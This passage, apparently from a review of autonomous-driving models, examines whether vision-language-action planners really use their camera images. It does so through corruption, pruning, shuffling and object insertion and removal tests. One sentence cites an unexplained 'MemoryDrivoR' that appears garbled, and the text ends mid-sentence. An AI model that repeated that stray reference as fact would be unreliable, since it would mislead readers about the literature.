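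The true value may well be far above the lower limit, because a path can move a long way without becoming much less accurate. In *CoVLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for planning with an extra roadside camera, replacing the roadside view with one from another scene increased the error at three seconds by only 0.065 metres but moved the planned positions by 0.73 metres on average. From the error alone, the planner would seem to ignore the roadside camera.

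The limit of 0.644 metres also applies only to the average. As in the braking example, a difference of several metres in one scene out of a hundred would barely change the average. The open-loop results therefore rule out a large effect of the image in most scenes, but the image could still have a large and correct effect in the few scenes that require one.

The text prompt probably accounts for much of the stability. When Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 120 clips, removing the car's motion history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had relatively more influence on sideways movement, which makes sense because past speed is a poor guide to where the road bends. There is no such comparison for Impromptu-VLA, because He and colleagues did not alter the text.

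### A model that usually crashes

In closed loop, every run has an obstacle the car must avoid, so the scores should show whether the model uses the image when it matters. Impromptu-VLA collides in 76.6 percent of runs with a clean image and 79.3 percent with no image, so having the image prevents a collision in roughly 3 runs out of 100.

The score also indicates that the model slows down little before it crashes. Runs without a collision earn 5 points each, which accounts for 1.1 to 1.2 of the 1.555 points, depending on how many of those runs ended off the road. The remaining points average about 0.5 or 0.6 per run with a collision, which corresponds to an impact speed only 13 to 15 percent lower than for a car that does nothing.

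Poor rendering is unlikely to be the main cause. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that also output the objects they detect. In the stationary scenarios, both detected the obstacle at least 96 percent of the time when it was 5 to 25 metres away, yet the paths from their networks led to collisions in 88 and 96 percent of runs. Ljungbergh and colleagues then connected the same detectors to a simple rule that holds the car's speed but brakes if something is in the way less than two seconds ahead. With this rule, the car hit the obstacle in fewer than 10 percent of runs. In the tests by Chi and colleagues, Impromptu-VLA hit the obstacle in 70 percent of runs.

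So the rendered images contain enough information to avoid most stationary obstacles, but Impromptu-VLA makes little use of it. This limits what altering the images can reveal. If the planned path seldom depends on the vehicle ahead, destroying the visual evidence of it can't make much difference. The loss from random noise may be small because the model had little ability to lose, so it doesn't show how much object-level information a competent driving model would need.

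Low scores are common on this benchmark. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) presents an average of 2.25 and a collision rate of 59.4 percent as a substantial improvement on earlier methods. The results for Impromptu-VLA itself also disagree, which is more troubling. Chi and colleagues report a score of 2.15 and a collision rate of 65.5 percent for their three-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.555 and 76.6 percent in the table above. Both gaps are larger than the effect of any of the 15 alterations. The zero for leaving the road can explain at most 0.075 points of the difference in score. The rest may come from different model weights, simulator settings or random variation. Until someone finds the cause, it is hard to know how far to trust differences of 5 or 10 percent.

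The extra rule matters more for the random-noise result. Noise lowered the collision rate from 76.6 to 73.7 percent but raised the share of runs that left the road from 1.5 to 5.4 percent. Under the original rules, a run that leaves the road without hitting the other vehicle would earn 5 points. If every off-road run avoided the other vehicle, noise would score 1.741 and the clean image 1.630, so the 5.4 percent loss in score would become a gain. He and colleagues' rule is reasonable, since driving off the road is not a success, but the result seems to reflect worse steering more than a failure to notice the other vehicle.

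A planner can also avoid a collision while driving badly. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes a planner that avoided a stationary vehicle in NeuroNCAP by swerving sharply into the oncoming lane. The benchmark counts this as a full success.

He and colleagues suggest that the higher score under block-8 shuffling was similarly undeserved, because the scrambled scene looked more complicated and the model drove more cautiously. This is plausible, but they give no speeds to support it. NeuroNCAP can't be used to test this explanation either, since every scenario contains a real threat and the score has no penalty for needless braking. An experimenter could test it by scrambling the image of an empty road and checking whether the car slows down there too.

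### Differences that could be chance

Discarding more of the model's visual tokens does not consistently do more harm, though it should if the model needed most of them. FastV lowers the score by 17.4 percent when it discards half the tokens, but by only 5.0 percent when it discards three-quarters and 6.4 percent when it discards nine-tenths. With nine-tenths gone, the model collides slightly less often than with the clean image. Random pruning also does the most damage at 50 percent.

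The way FastV selects tokens may be partly responsible. *Prune2Drive* (2025) found that in driving images FastV tends to keep tokens from late in the sequence, whatever they show. In a single image read row by row, those tokens would come from the bottom, which mostly shows nearby road. Changing the pruning rate would then change which part of the scene is kept as well as how much of it. But this can't explain the results for random pruning.

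Chance is the simpler explanation, and He and colleagues give no confidence intervals to help rule it out. The benchmark's design allows a rough estimate of the margin. It uses 14 drives and three types of scenario, which gives at most 42 scenarios if each drive supplies no more than one of each type. At 30 runs per scenario, each alteration has at most 1,260 runs. If these runs were all independent, two collision rates near 77 percent would have to differ by about 3.3 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95 percent level.

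Only five of the 15 alterations pass that test: downsampling by 75 and 90 percent, positional shuffling, random pruning at 50 percent and, barely, block-8 shuffling. Noise and image removal fail. The true margin could be wider, because 30 variations on one scenario tend to have similar results, or narrower if each run were compared with its counterpart in the same scenario.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report from another closed-loop driving challenge, makes such a matched comparison. It gives the difference between each pair of systems across the same 150 scenes, with a 95 percent confidence interval, and tracks the outcome of each scene. Before the team added emergency braking, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes. With braking, it still caused a collision in 9 of those scenes, earned a full score in 9, and was hit from behind by another vehicle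 in 11. The same analysis of He and colleagues' runs could show whether block-8 shuffling prevented particular crashes or only replaced them with others.

### Which level does each alteration test?

Even if every difference in the table were reliable, it would be hard to tell which kind of visual information each one concerns. He and colleagues define channel-level alterations as changes to low-level signals that leave the "semantic layout" intact, but they write that the noise condition "removes semantic content". The second description is the accurate one, since a picture of random noise has no road, van or traffic light in it. The noise result therefore cannot show what happens when pixel quality declines but the scene remains recognisable.

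Downsampling has the opposite problem, since it reduces sharpness first and removes objects only when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the object's size, distance and contrast. He and colleagues did not measure whether the obstacles were still detectable after 75 or 90 percent downsampling, so the largest effects in their study could come from the loss of either sharpness or object information.

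Pruning removes less information than the percentages suggest, because a surviving token can contain information about a van even when the tokens covering the van have been removed. Pruning also does limited harm outside driving. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that compressing the visual tokens of LLaVA 1.5, a general vision-language model, only slightly reduced its accuracy on standard image questions, even when a single token was left.

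Shuffling may also fail to destroy spatial structure. *Beyond Semantics* found that shuffling the tokens of LLaVA 1.5 did little damage, possibly because a token's contents partly encode where it came from. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied several models, including Qwen2-VL, a predecessor of the network behind Impromptu-VLA. Their vision encoders wrote information about the order of objects into the visual tokens, and removing it made the models significantly worse at spatial questions. After global shuffling, Impromptu-VLA may therefore still receive the information that an obstacle is straight ahead, even though the position index is wrong.

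Both kinds of full shuffling pair each patch's contents with a random position index. They differ in the order in which the tokens enter the language model, which matters in Qwen2.5-VL because each token can draw only on those that precede it. After global shuffling, the indices still arrive in their normal sequence, but after positional shuffling they arrive in a random one that never occurred in training. That unfamiliar sequence may explain why positional shuffling does more harm (15.8 percent, against 7.0 for global shuffling). He and colleagues instead interpret the difference as evidence that spatial indexing matters more than the arrangement of the contents.

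Unfamiliar input also complicates the comparison between noise and no image. Because noise did less harm, He and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an image contributes more to safety than its detailed content does. The planner in *CoVLM-Bench* showed a similar pattern. Its error at three seconds was 4.91 metres with the correct roadside view, 4.98 with a view from the wrong scene, 5.09 with a blank image and 5.78 with no roadside input. Blanking the image therefore raised the error by only about a fifth as much as removing it. A network trained with an image in every prompt may plan badly without one because the prompt's format has changed, whatever the image would have shown.

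### Two readings of the same table

He and colleagues compare blurring with pruning. Blurring damages the image before the encoder processes it and lowers the closed-loop score by up to 31.5 percent. Pruning discards tokens after encoding and lowers the score by at most 17.4 percent. They infer that the encoder needs enough detail to form a meaningful representation of the scene, and that the planner can then work from a compact set of high-level features. They also conclude that low-level pixel quality is not the dominant factor, because replacing the whole image with noise lowers the score by only 5.4 percent.

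The same numbers could also support nearly the opposite interpretation, that the model's driving depends on the sharpness of the image and hardly at all on its content. Blur reduces the sharpness of the scene and leaves its layout mostly intact, but it does the most harm. Noise does much less harm, although it removes every object.

Neither reading easily explains why the collision rate is higher with a heavily blurred image (85.0 percent) than with no image (79.3 percent). Removing the image takes away more information of every kind than blurring it does, so lost information alone cannot explain the difference, and the blurred image must contribute something harmful.

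He et al. suggest that a blurred image may look like a clear road to the model. The road surface is large enough to remain visible, but a distant car is not, so the model plans as if nothing were in the way. It would then still be responding to scene content, but to content the blur had distorted. Alternatively, the model could be using smoothness itself as a cue. Open roads at higher speeds may tend to produce smoother images in the training data, and the model could have learned this association without using objects at all. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

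He and colleagues describe one run in which the image clearly had an effect. A stationary vehicle blocks the car's path, and by the sixth time step Impromptu-VLA has begun to slow down. Without the image, it continues close to the path that the human driver took in the original recording, where nothing blocked the way. It still slows down when 75 percent of the tokens are discarded at random or when all of them are shuffled, though less when tokens are discarded. This suggests that the model can respond correctly to an obstacle, at least sometimes. But this is a single chosen run, and it lacks the most useful comparison, which is the same road with the image intact and the vehicle gone. Park and Shim's test of the same model, with an inserted vehicle, comes closer to that comparison.

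The easiest way to tell the two readings apart would be to run an object detector on the downsampled images. If it still finds the obstacle at 75 percent downsampling and the car drives into it anyway, the extra crashes do not come from a loss of object-level information in the image. A more direct test would be to blur only part of the image. If object content matters, blurring the obstacle alone should cause most of the extra collisions, and keeping it sharp in an otherwise blurred image should prevent them. If overall sharpness matters, the model should do worse as more of the image is blurred, wherever the obstacle is.

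The missing control would be a test on an empty road, where blurring the image hides nothing the car could hit. A model that drives faster there when the image is blurred must be responding to the blur itself. The last comparison would apply Song and colleagues' image swap in closed loop, replacing the view of the obstacle with a sharp image of a clear road. A model that needs only a sharp image would crash about as often as it does with the correct one, while a model that uses the objects it sees would crash more.

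## Do driving models rely on low-level image cues?

Blurring the image made Impromptu-VLA crash more often. The model may have been unable to recognise the obstacle, or it may have used smoothness as a cue for choosing its path. Blurred images may also be rare in the training data, in which case the unfamiliar input could have disturbed the model and shifted its path in no particular direction. Papers often count all three as reliance on low-level cues, but the term should cover only the use of smoothness to choose the path.

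To show that an image change disturbs a driving model, an experimenter must alter the image without changing the scene's content. If the model does worse because detail was lost, the damage should be greatest where objects matter. Showing that the model uses a cue requires stronger evidence, because its path must shift in a predictable direction whenever the cue appears, even in scenes where the cue is irrelevant.

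### Noise, fog and darkness

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded clips, each altered in eight ways with random noise, brightness changes and artificial fog. With unaltered images, the model's planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the human driver's over 6.4 seconds. The strongest noise raised this to 2.30 metres. Dimming the images to 40 percent of their brightness added only 0.05 metres, which could be due to chance.

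The model's own path moved more than these errors suggest. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count the clips in which it shifted by "more than 5 metres": 19 percent with the faintest noise, 52 percent in darkness and 71 percent with the strongest noise. They consider such a shift enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. But their formula adds up the shifts at all 64 points of the path:

$$\lVert \hat{T}_{\text{clean}}-\hat{T}_{\text{altered}}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} d_t^{\,2}}$$

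Here $d_t$ is the distance between the two paths at point $t$. If every point moved by the same distance, the total would be eight times that distance, so the 5-metre threshold corresponds to only about 0.63 metres per point.

Some of the movement in the paths may also come from the random sampling that Alpamayo R1 uses to generate its output, rather than the pixels. The researchers fixed the random seed, which makes each run repeatable, but a tiny change in the input can still lead to a different sample. Running the clean images again with another seed would show how much the paths vary when the images stay the same.

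Road users probably remain recognisable in faint noise and moderate darkness, but dense fog and strong noise may hide some of them. The added error was largest when the car had to obey a stop signal (up to 0.36 metres) or follow another vehicle (0.34), and smaller when it was passing one (0.14 under heavy noise). In one noisy clip, the model's explanation changed from keeping a distance to the vehicle ahead to keeping its lane because nothing needed attention. Strong noise therefore seems to cause at least part of the added error by hiding objects.

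*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared older end-to-end planners without language models (UniAD and VAD) with planners built on vision-language models (DriveVLM and OpenEMMA). The tests used nuScenes images with simulated weather, lighting and motion blur. The team re-implemented DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their published designs. Each table cell gives the average distance from the human path and the collision rate.

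| Planner | Clean | Brighter | Darker | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m, 0.13% | 0.82 m, 0.52% | 0.84 m, 0.35% | 1.05 m, 0.69% | 1.18 m, 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m, 0.22% | 0.74 m, 0.32% | 0.77 m, 0.45% | 1.11 m, 0.89% | 0.96 m, 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m, 0.29% | 0.81 m, 0.45% | 0.85 m, 0.50% | 0.86 m, 0.49% | 0.77 m, 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m, 0.58% | 1.08 m, 0.53% | 1.09 m, 0.55% | 1.10 m, 0.58% | 1.09 m, 0.54% |

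Brightening the image quadruples UniAD's collision rate, even though it doesn't change where any vehicle is. The change in brightness itself seems to disturb the model, unless the brightest images wash out some of the objects.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based planners are more robust, but OpenEMMA may appear robust because it relies little on the image. Its error rises to nearly the same value under every image change, and its collision rate never rises. Liao and colleagues attribute the steady collision rate to its high starting point, but a rate of 0.58 percent could still rise a lot. OpenEMMA also receives five seconds of speed and curvature history, and a planner that worked mainly from those numbers would look just as robust.

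### When the pixels are not to blame

*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of the same point. It uses a benchmark that re-renders nuScenes images as if the cameras were higher, lower, tilted or one metre further forward, while the road, the traffic and the right path stay the same. The most stable planner is AD-MLP, which has no camera, so its error is 0.29 metres in every condition.

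When Hashimoto and colleagues moved the cameras forward, VAD's error barely changed (0.72 metres before, 0.71 after), while DiffusionDrive's rose from 0.57 to 1.57 metres and their own model's rose from 0.49 to 6.61 metres. The altered pixels caused almost none of the increase in their own model's error. When they kept the altered images but gave the model the original calibration numbers, which describe where each camera sits on the car, the error fell to 0.51 metres and the collision rate fell from 5.21 to 0.29 percent. The model uses the calibration to compute a 3D position for every pixel, and the new numbers produced positions unlike those in training.

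Adversarial images, which an optimiser alters to make a model fail, also move planned paths. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes natural-looking images designed to make a mapping network miss road boundaries. These images moved VAD's path by an average of 0.54 metres from the one it planned using unaltered images, although the optimiser had no access to VAD. An attack that altered individual pixels moved it by 0.46 metres. VAD is therefore sensitive to such changes, but the optimiser looks for any change that causes a failure, so the results reveal little about which cues VAD relies on in ordinary driving. The change also isn't purely low-level if the altered image no longer appears to show a road boundary.

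### Lost detail or unfamiliar input?

The type of error can help show whether a corrupted image disturbs the model's processing or hides objects from it. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), severe noise lowered DiffusionDrive's NAVSIM score from 88.0 to 78.1. The component score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.2 to 90.4, while the score for staying on the drivable area fell only from 96.1 to 94.8. Noise, like blur, would probably hide a distant car before it hid the road.

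Retraining is a stronger test because it cannot restore detail that the image has lost. *RoCA* (2025) reports that SparseDrive-S, another end-to-end planner, had an error of 0.729 metres and a collision rate of 0.369 percent on motion-blurred images. Further training on blurred images reduced these to 0.573 metres and 0.118 percent, so much of the original damage must have come from unfamiliarity with blur. For low light, the error fell slightly after retraining, but the collision rate rose from 0.145 to 0.228 percent.

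*Coordinating Perception and Planning* also adjusts planners at test time. Across six models, this removed an average of 58 percent of the path error added by severe fog, but only 23 percent of the added collisions. The remaining collisions may involve vehicles the fog had hidden, although the adjustment may simply work less well for collisions.

### The same road in different weather

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change the appearance of driving scenes without removing detail. They used an image generator to restyle 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten ways, including heavy snow, dusk, a vintage photograph and a toy-like simulation, while keeping the layout nearly the same. They tested three planners that don't use language models on unfamiliar styles. They also rebuilt each planner around DINOv3, a general-purpose vision encoder, and froze the encoder so that training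 on driving data could not change it. The scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Own encoder, original images | Own encoder, restyled | Frozen DINOv3, original images | Frozen DINOv3, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive, image-only | 87.3 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

The DINOv3 versions lose one percent or less on the restyled images, so the restyling must have preserved nearly everything they needed. This mainly confirms that it preserved the road layout, since MemoryDrivoR did well on NAVSIM without seeing current traffic.

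Wang and colleagues conclude that the original planners rely too much on texture. Their best evidence is that training the encoder on driving data made one planner, LTF, more sensitive to appearance. They built two versions of LTF with the same DINOv3 encoder, which differed only in whether they froze the encoder or kept training it on driving data. Both scored 86.4 on the original images, but on the restyled ones the frozen version scored 84.5 and the other scored 79.9.

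This is the closest any of these tests comes to showing that planners use a low-level cue, but the evidence is indirect. The extra training may have taught the encoder that certain textures predict certain paths. It may also have damaged the general features that DINOv3 had learned earlier, without making the path depend on texture. Separating these explanations would require checking whether a given style shifts the path in the same direction across many scenes.

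GTRS-Dense shows a hint of such a shift. It drove less far on the restyled images, where its score for progress along the road fell from 81.8 to 75.9. But slowing down may be the right response to snow or heavy rain, because weather affects grip and visibility and is therefore part of the scene's meaning. The benchmark scores the planner as if the original conditions still held.

Closed-loop results show the same contrast between encoders. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained small driving policies and tested them in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. Changing from day to night reduced success by about 31 percent, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7 percent. Policies that used frozen features from large vision models stayed above 85 percent success when three conditions changed at once, while all the others fell below 50 percent.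 The test scenes differed from the training scenes, and darkness hides part of the road, so this comparison controls scene content less tightly than restyling does.

### A shortcut made of rendering errors

comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software, has described a clear example of a low-level shortcut. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a policy that steers from camera images. A policy that only copies recorded drives sees few examples of a car that has drifted out of position. When they trained one this way, it settled into a sensible lane position in only 5 of 24 simulated tests.

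One remedy is to simulate the drift. For each recorded image, the simulator estimates the distance to every pixel and renders the view the camera would have had from a different position, such as half a metre to the left. The training target for this new view is the steering that brings the car back towards the human driver's path.

Errors in the distance estimates distort surfaces in the re-projected image. Reflections and headlight beams look wrong from the new angle, and the simulator has to estimate what was hidden behind objects. These artefacts grow as the simulated camera moves away from the real one, and they depend on the direction it moves. If it moves to the left, for example, a strip of estimated background appears along the left edge of nearby objects.

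The same movement determines the correct steering, because a car that is too far left needs to steer right. In the training data, guessed strips on the left edges of images therefore predict steering to the right. A network can reduce its training error by using the strips instead of the lane markings. Goff and colleagues report that their policy exploited the correlation between artefacts and position. Real road images contain no such strips, so a policy that depended on them would lose the signal it uses to correct its steering.

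To prevent this, they limited how much information could pass from the vision network to the part that chooses the steering. They added random noise to the vision network's output during training, so that each number in the output could carry only a limited number of bits:

$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the two are equal, each number carries half a bit, so 1,400 such numbers would reach the team's limit of roughly 700 bits. The vision network learns to predict lane lines, road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path. Under a tight limit, features that help with those predictions should displace faint traces of the rendering process.

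The resulting policy passed all 24 lane-position tests and all 20 lane-change tests. These tests ran in a different simulator that didn't re-project images, so the policy could not have passed by using re-projection artefacts. It also steered real cars on 47,047 trips. But Goff and colleagues don't report results with and without the information limit, so the size of the original shortcut is unknown. One way to measure it would be to add the artefacts of a leftward shift to an image taken from the lane centre and check whether the policy steers right.

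None of the tests on driving VLAs identifies a comparable cue. There is fairly good evidence that low-level changes disturb these models, but little evidence that the models use low-level cues to choose their paths.

### Planning from half the patches

In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) suspect that redundant visual features allow a more diffuse kind of shortcut. Their policy receives visual tokens, called patch descriptors, from BLIP-2, a general vision-language model. Each descriptor represents one patch of the image but also contains information about the rest of the scene. Across 10,000 frames, 17 of 64 independent directions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the descriptors. They argue that this redundancy lets a policy fit accidental patterns that fail under new conditions.

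Stochastic patch selection removes some of the repetition. For each frame, it picks a new random half of the patches and computes descriptors only for those. It fills the other positions with zeros, so the remaining descriptors keep their places in the image. The policy has to learn to drive from whichever patches remain. The random selection continues after training, which makes the system about 2.4 times faster.

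Mallak and colleagues trained the policy on rural roads in dry summer daylight and tested it in VISTA under 14 other combinations of place, season, weather, time and road users. The score is the share of a roughly 20-second drive that the car completes before it leaves its lane, comes too close to an object or points in the wrong direction. The average score rose from 84.2 percent with all patches to 90.4 percent with half of them. Eight of the nine variants they trained beat the earlier method.

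These gains are consistent with reliance on spurious correlations but don't establish it. Randomly withholding inputs during training often helps networks generalise, and the experiments don't identify a specific misleading cue. The largest gain, from 62 to 82 percent, came on dry urban roads in summer daylight, where the place had changed but the season, weather and time of day had not. On rural roads with cars as the other road users, the gain was 3 points both at night (89 to 92 percent) and in snow (96 to 99 percent). The method may therefore reduce dependence on the layout of rural roads as much as on light or texture.

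Mallak and colleagues also prove that a large enough random sample of patches preserves the main structure of the descriptors, provided that no single patch contributes much information that the others lack. A distant pedestrian who fills one patch could break that condition. The method would drop that patch's descriptor in half of all frames, and the policy would then depend on whatever information about the pedestrian had reached the neighbouring patches.

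## Does the planned path change when an object is added or removed?

Noise, blur and missing patches damage much of the image at once, so it is hard to tell which objects a plan depends on. Counterfactual edits avoid this problem by changing a single object. They can also make the correct response clear. If an edit puts a vehicle in the car's way, the plan should be to slow down or steer around it.

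### A vehicle pasted into the road

Park and Shim pasted a picture of a nearby vehicle in front of the car in nuScenes images and kept the ego status, command and past path the same. They compared where each model's plan put the car after three seconds, with and without the picture. A negative change means the plan covers less distance when the picture is added.

| Model | Plans that slow down | Average change at three seconds |
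|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA | 38.8% | 0.00 m |
| OpenDriveVLA | 44.2% | −0.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 54.5% | −0.12 m |
| Park and Shim's own model | 63.8% | −1.04 m |

The three existing models hardly respond on average. About half of the plans would slow down even if the picture merely disturbed them at random, so the middle column may make the models look more responsive than they are. Two of the models fall below half, perhaps because some of their plans did not change at all.

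Park and Shim designed their own model to depend more on its images, but over a third of its plans do not slow down. The end of its path moves by an average of 2.51 metres in either direction. When shorter and longer paths are allowed to cancel out, the average path is only 1.04 metres shorter, so many plans must have got longer. If all the plans that did not slow down got longer, they did so by about 2 metres on average, and the others got shorter by about 2.8 metres.

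In Park and Shim's road-or-sky control, a smaller picture of a vehicle, placed on the road near the horizon, shortened this model's path by 0.54 metres on average, while a picture of the same size in the sky lengthened it by 0.10 metres. The picture on the road had the larger effect in 65.5 percent of samples, so position matters. But the picture in the sky still moved the end of the path by 1.04 metres on average, ignoring direction, so part of the response is to the disturbance itself. Park and Shim ran this control only on their own model.

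Even the largest average in the table is small compared with what an obstacle requires. In the junction example, the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the van is 20 metres ahead. To stop just short of it, the car has to brake steadily at 2.5 metres per second squared:

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2 \cdot 20} = 2.5$$

After three seconds, the car would have covered 18.75 metres instead of 30, a change of −11.25 metres. A change of −1.04 metres corresponds to braking at 0.23 metres per second squared, and the car would hit the van at 9.5 metres per second. With Alpamayo-R1's average change, the car would hit the van at almost its initial speed.

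Most nuScenes driving is slower than this, but the gap remains even at 6 metres per second, where stopping for a vehicle 10 metres ahead would shorten the three-second path by about 8 metres.

Some of the unchanged plans were correct, however. The car may already have been standing still or braking for a real vehicle. A still picture also doesn't show whether the pasted vehicle is moving, and the car may not need to brake for a vehicle travelling ahead at the same speed. A flat picture pasted over a photograph may also not look enough like a vehicle on the road for the model to process it as one.

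### Hazards on the car's recorded path

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems. It inserts rendered 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes, exactly where the car's front bumper was between half a second and two seconds later in the recording. A car that drove as recorded would therefore hit the object. The object and its shadow appear in every camera view and past frame that should show them, and no other pixels change. An ordinary object detector found the object in 99.3 percent of the edited front-camera images.

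The tests covered four driving VLAs and two world-action models, which start from a network that generates video instead of one that processes images and text. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset, with the car moving at 5 to 40 kilometres per hour.

Each model plans once from the original images and once from images with an inserted object. Theodoridis and colleagues check both plans against that object. The first plan was made without the object, so it shows what would happen if the model ignored it. A plan is safe if it causes no collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays within the drivable area. The gain is the share of safe plans from the edited images minus the share from the original images.

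How hard the car has to brake depends on its speed $v$ and on $\tau$, the time it would take to reach the object. The object is $v\tau$ metres away, so a steady stop just before it requires

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2v\tau} = \frac{v}{2\tau}$$

At 10 metres per second and two seconds from contact, the situation is the same as with the van, and the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. At one second it must brake at 5, and at half a second at 10, which is emergency braking or beyond. The table gives the results for two seconds, the easiest setting. The first three result columns show the gain in percentage points. The last shows how much the planned speed at contact with the stationary car changes when neither plan avoids a collision.

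| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car | Contact speed, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 | −8.5 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 | −7.0 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 | −7.3 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 | −4.2 km/h |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 | −0.7 km/h |
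| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −1.1 km/h |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 | −0.8 km/h |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.8 km/h |

The last four models barely respond, even though the object always blocks the recorded path. Unfamiliar scenes can't be the reason, because the models were trained on NAVSIM data. Unavoidable collisions do not explain the result either, because the gains hardly changed when Theodoridis and colleagues left out every scene in which braking at 8 metres per second squared could not prevent the collision.

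A real car replans several times a second, but this seems unlikely to make up for a weak first plan. The tests with less warning approximate the later plans, and the models do no better in them. With one second of warning, AutoVLA's gain for the stationary car is 0.9 points and its contact speed falls by only 0.6 kilometres per hour.

The two Alpamayo models respond far more, which complicates Park and Shim's account of driving VLAs as largely ignoring their images. The Alpamayo models' responses are still inadequate. Even in the benchmark's best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62 percent of plans remain unsafe. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, both models recognise the inserted pedestrians in their written reasoning but mostly fail to act on them in their plans. Cercola and colleagues found the same kind of gap between reasoning and planning in simulation.

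The models' reasoning may also help explain their response to the inserted cars. In the NVIDIA scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 describes the car as stationary in only 33 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24 percent. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the training data has biased the models towards treating vehicles ahead as moving. If so, a model could identify the car correctly and still plan to follow it. It would be even easier for a model to mistake a stationary car for a moving one with Park and Shim's pasted picture.

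Theodoridis and colleagues cite two other recent studies with similar findings. Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians near the car's path and found that planners had rarely been avoiding them. Luo and colleagues used an image-editing model to add hazards to nuScenes images, and the planners frequently drove into these hazards.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited images to create rare situations and measured whether a model's reasoning and actions responded. After further training that rewarded agreement between the image, the reasoning and the path, their model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing one. That ratio is little evidence of safety, since a model that rarely brakes for hazards could become 1.6 times as responsive and still fail to brake for most of them.

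### Erasing the object that a model names

Removing an object also tests whether the planned path depends on it. If a model plans to slow down for a stopped truck, it should no longer plan to slow down when the truck is removed. Choosing an object that matters is difficult because most objects in a street scene should not affect the path.

For each NVIDIA scene, Manalu and colleagues identified the object that the model's written reasoning gave as the reason for its manoeuvre, such as "the stopped truck". They kept only cases with a single physical object that they could remove. A detector located the object from that phrase, a segmentation model outlined it, and a video model extended the outline to the remaining frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object and corrected the outlines by hand.

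Manalu and colleagues then needed to erase the object without leaving traces. Five people rated three erasing methods, and ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It also removes an object's shadow, reflections and glare, which matters because a red glow on the road could still indicate a braking car after the car is gone. They discarded edits with such remnants, leaving 157 erased objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

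In every case examined, the reasoning text no longer treated the erased object as present. The text therefore depends on object-level information in the images. The planned path, however, did not always change to match the text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated a plan to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, the text changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed nearly the same.

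This is weak evidence about the path. Manalu and colleagues define a distance between the paths before and after removal, but they report no values, and they don't count how often the path and the new reasoning disagreed. The disagreement may also have little to do with the edit. Even with unedited images, when Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan is to move left or right, its path ends up on that side less than half the time. The results are therefore compatible with the paths responding strongly to the erased objects or hardly at all.

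Some of Chembu and colleagues' questions describe the change in words, which avoids editing the image. In one, the model must imagine that a parked truck on the other side of the road had started drifting towards the centre line, say whether the car could have continued without steering, and plan a path for the next second and a half. A correct answer would show that the model can plan around a truck described in words, but a truck in the image might still have no effect on its path.

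### Ranking all the objects in a scene

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured how far the path planned by Alpamayo 1 (called Alpamayo-R1 in other papers) moves when each object they could detect is removed. They took the frame with the most objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes and erased the objects one at a time with an image generator, which produced 3,062 pairs of images.

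Because of the randomness in Alpamayo's paths, Panda and colleagues averaged several for each image before comparing them. Let $\bar{p}_t$ be the average planned position at time point $t$, with the original or the edited image, and $T$ the number of time points. Their two measures are

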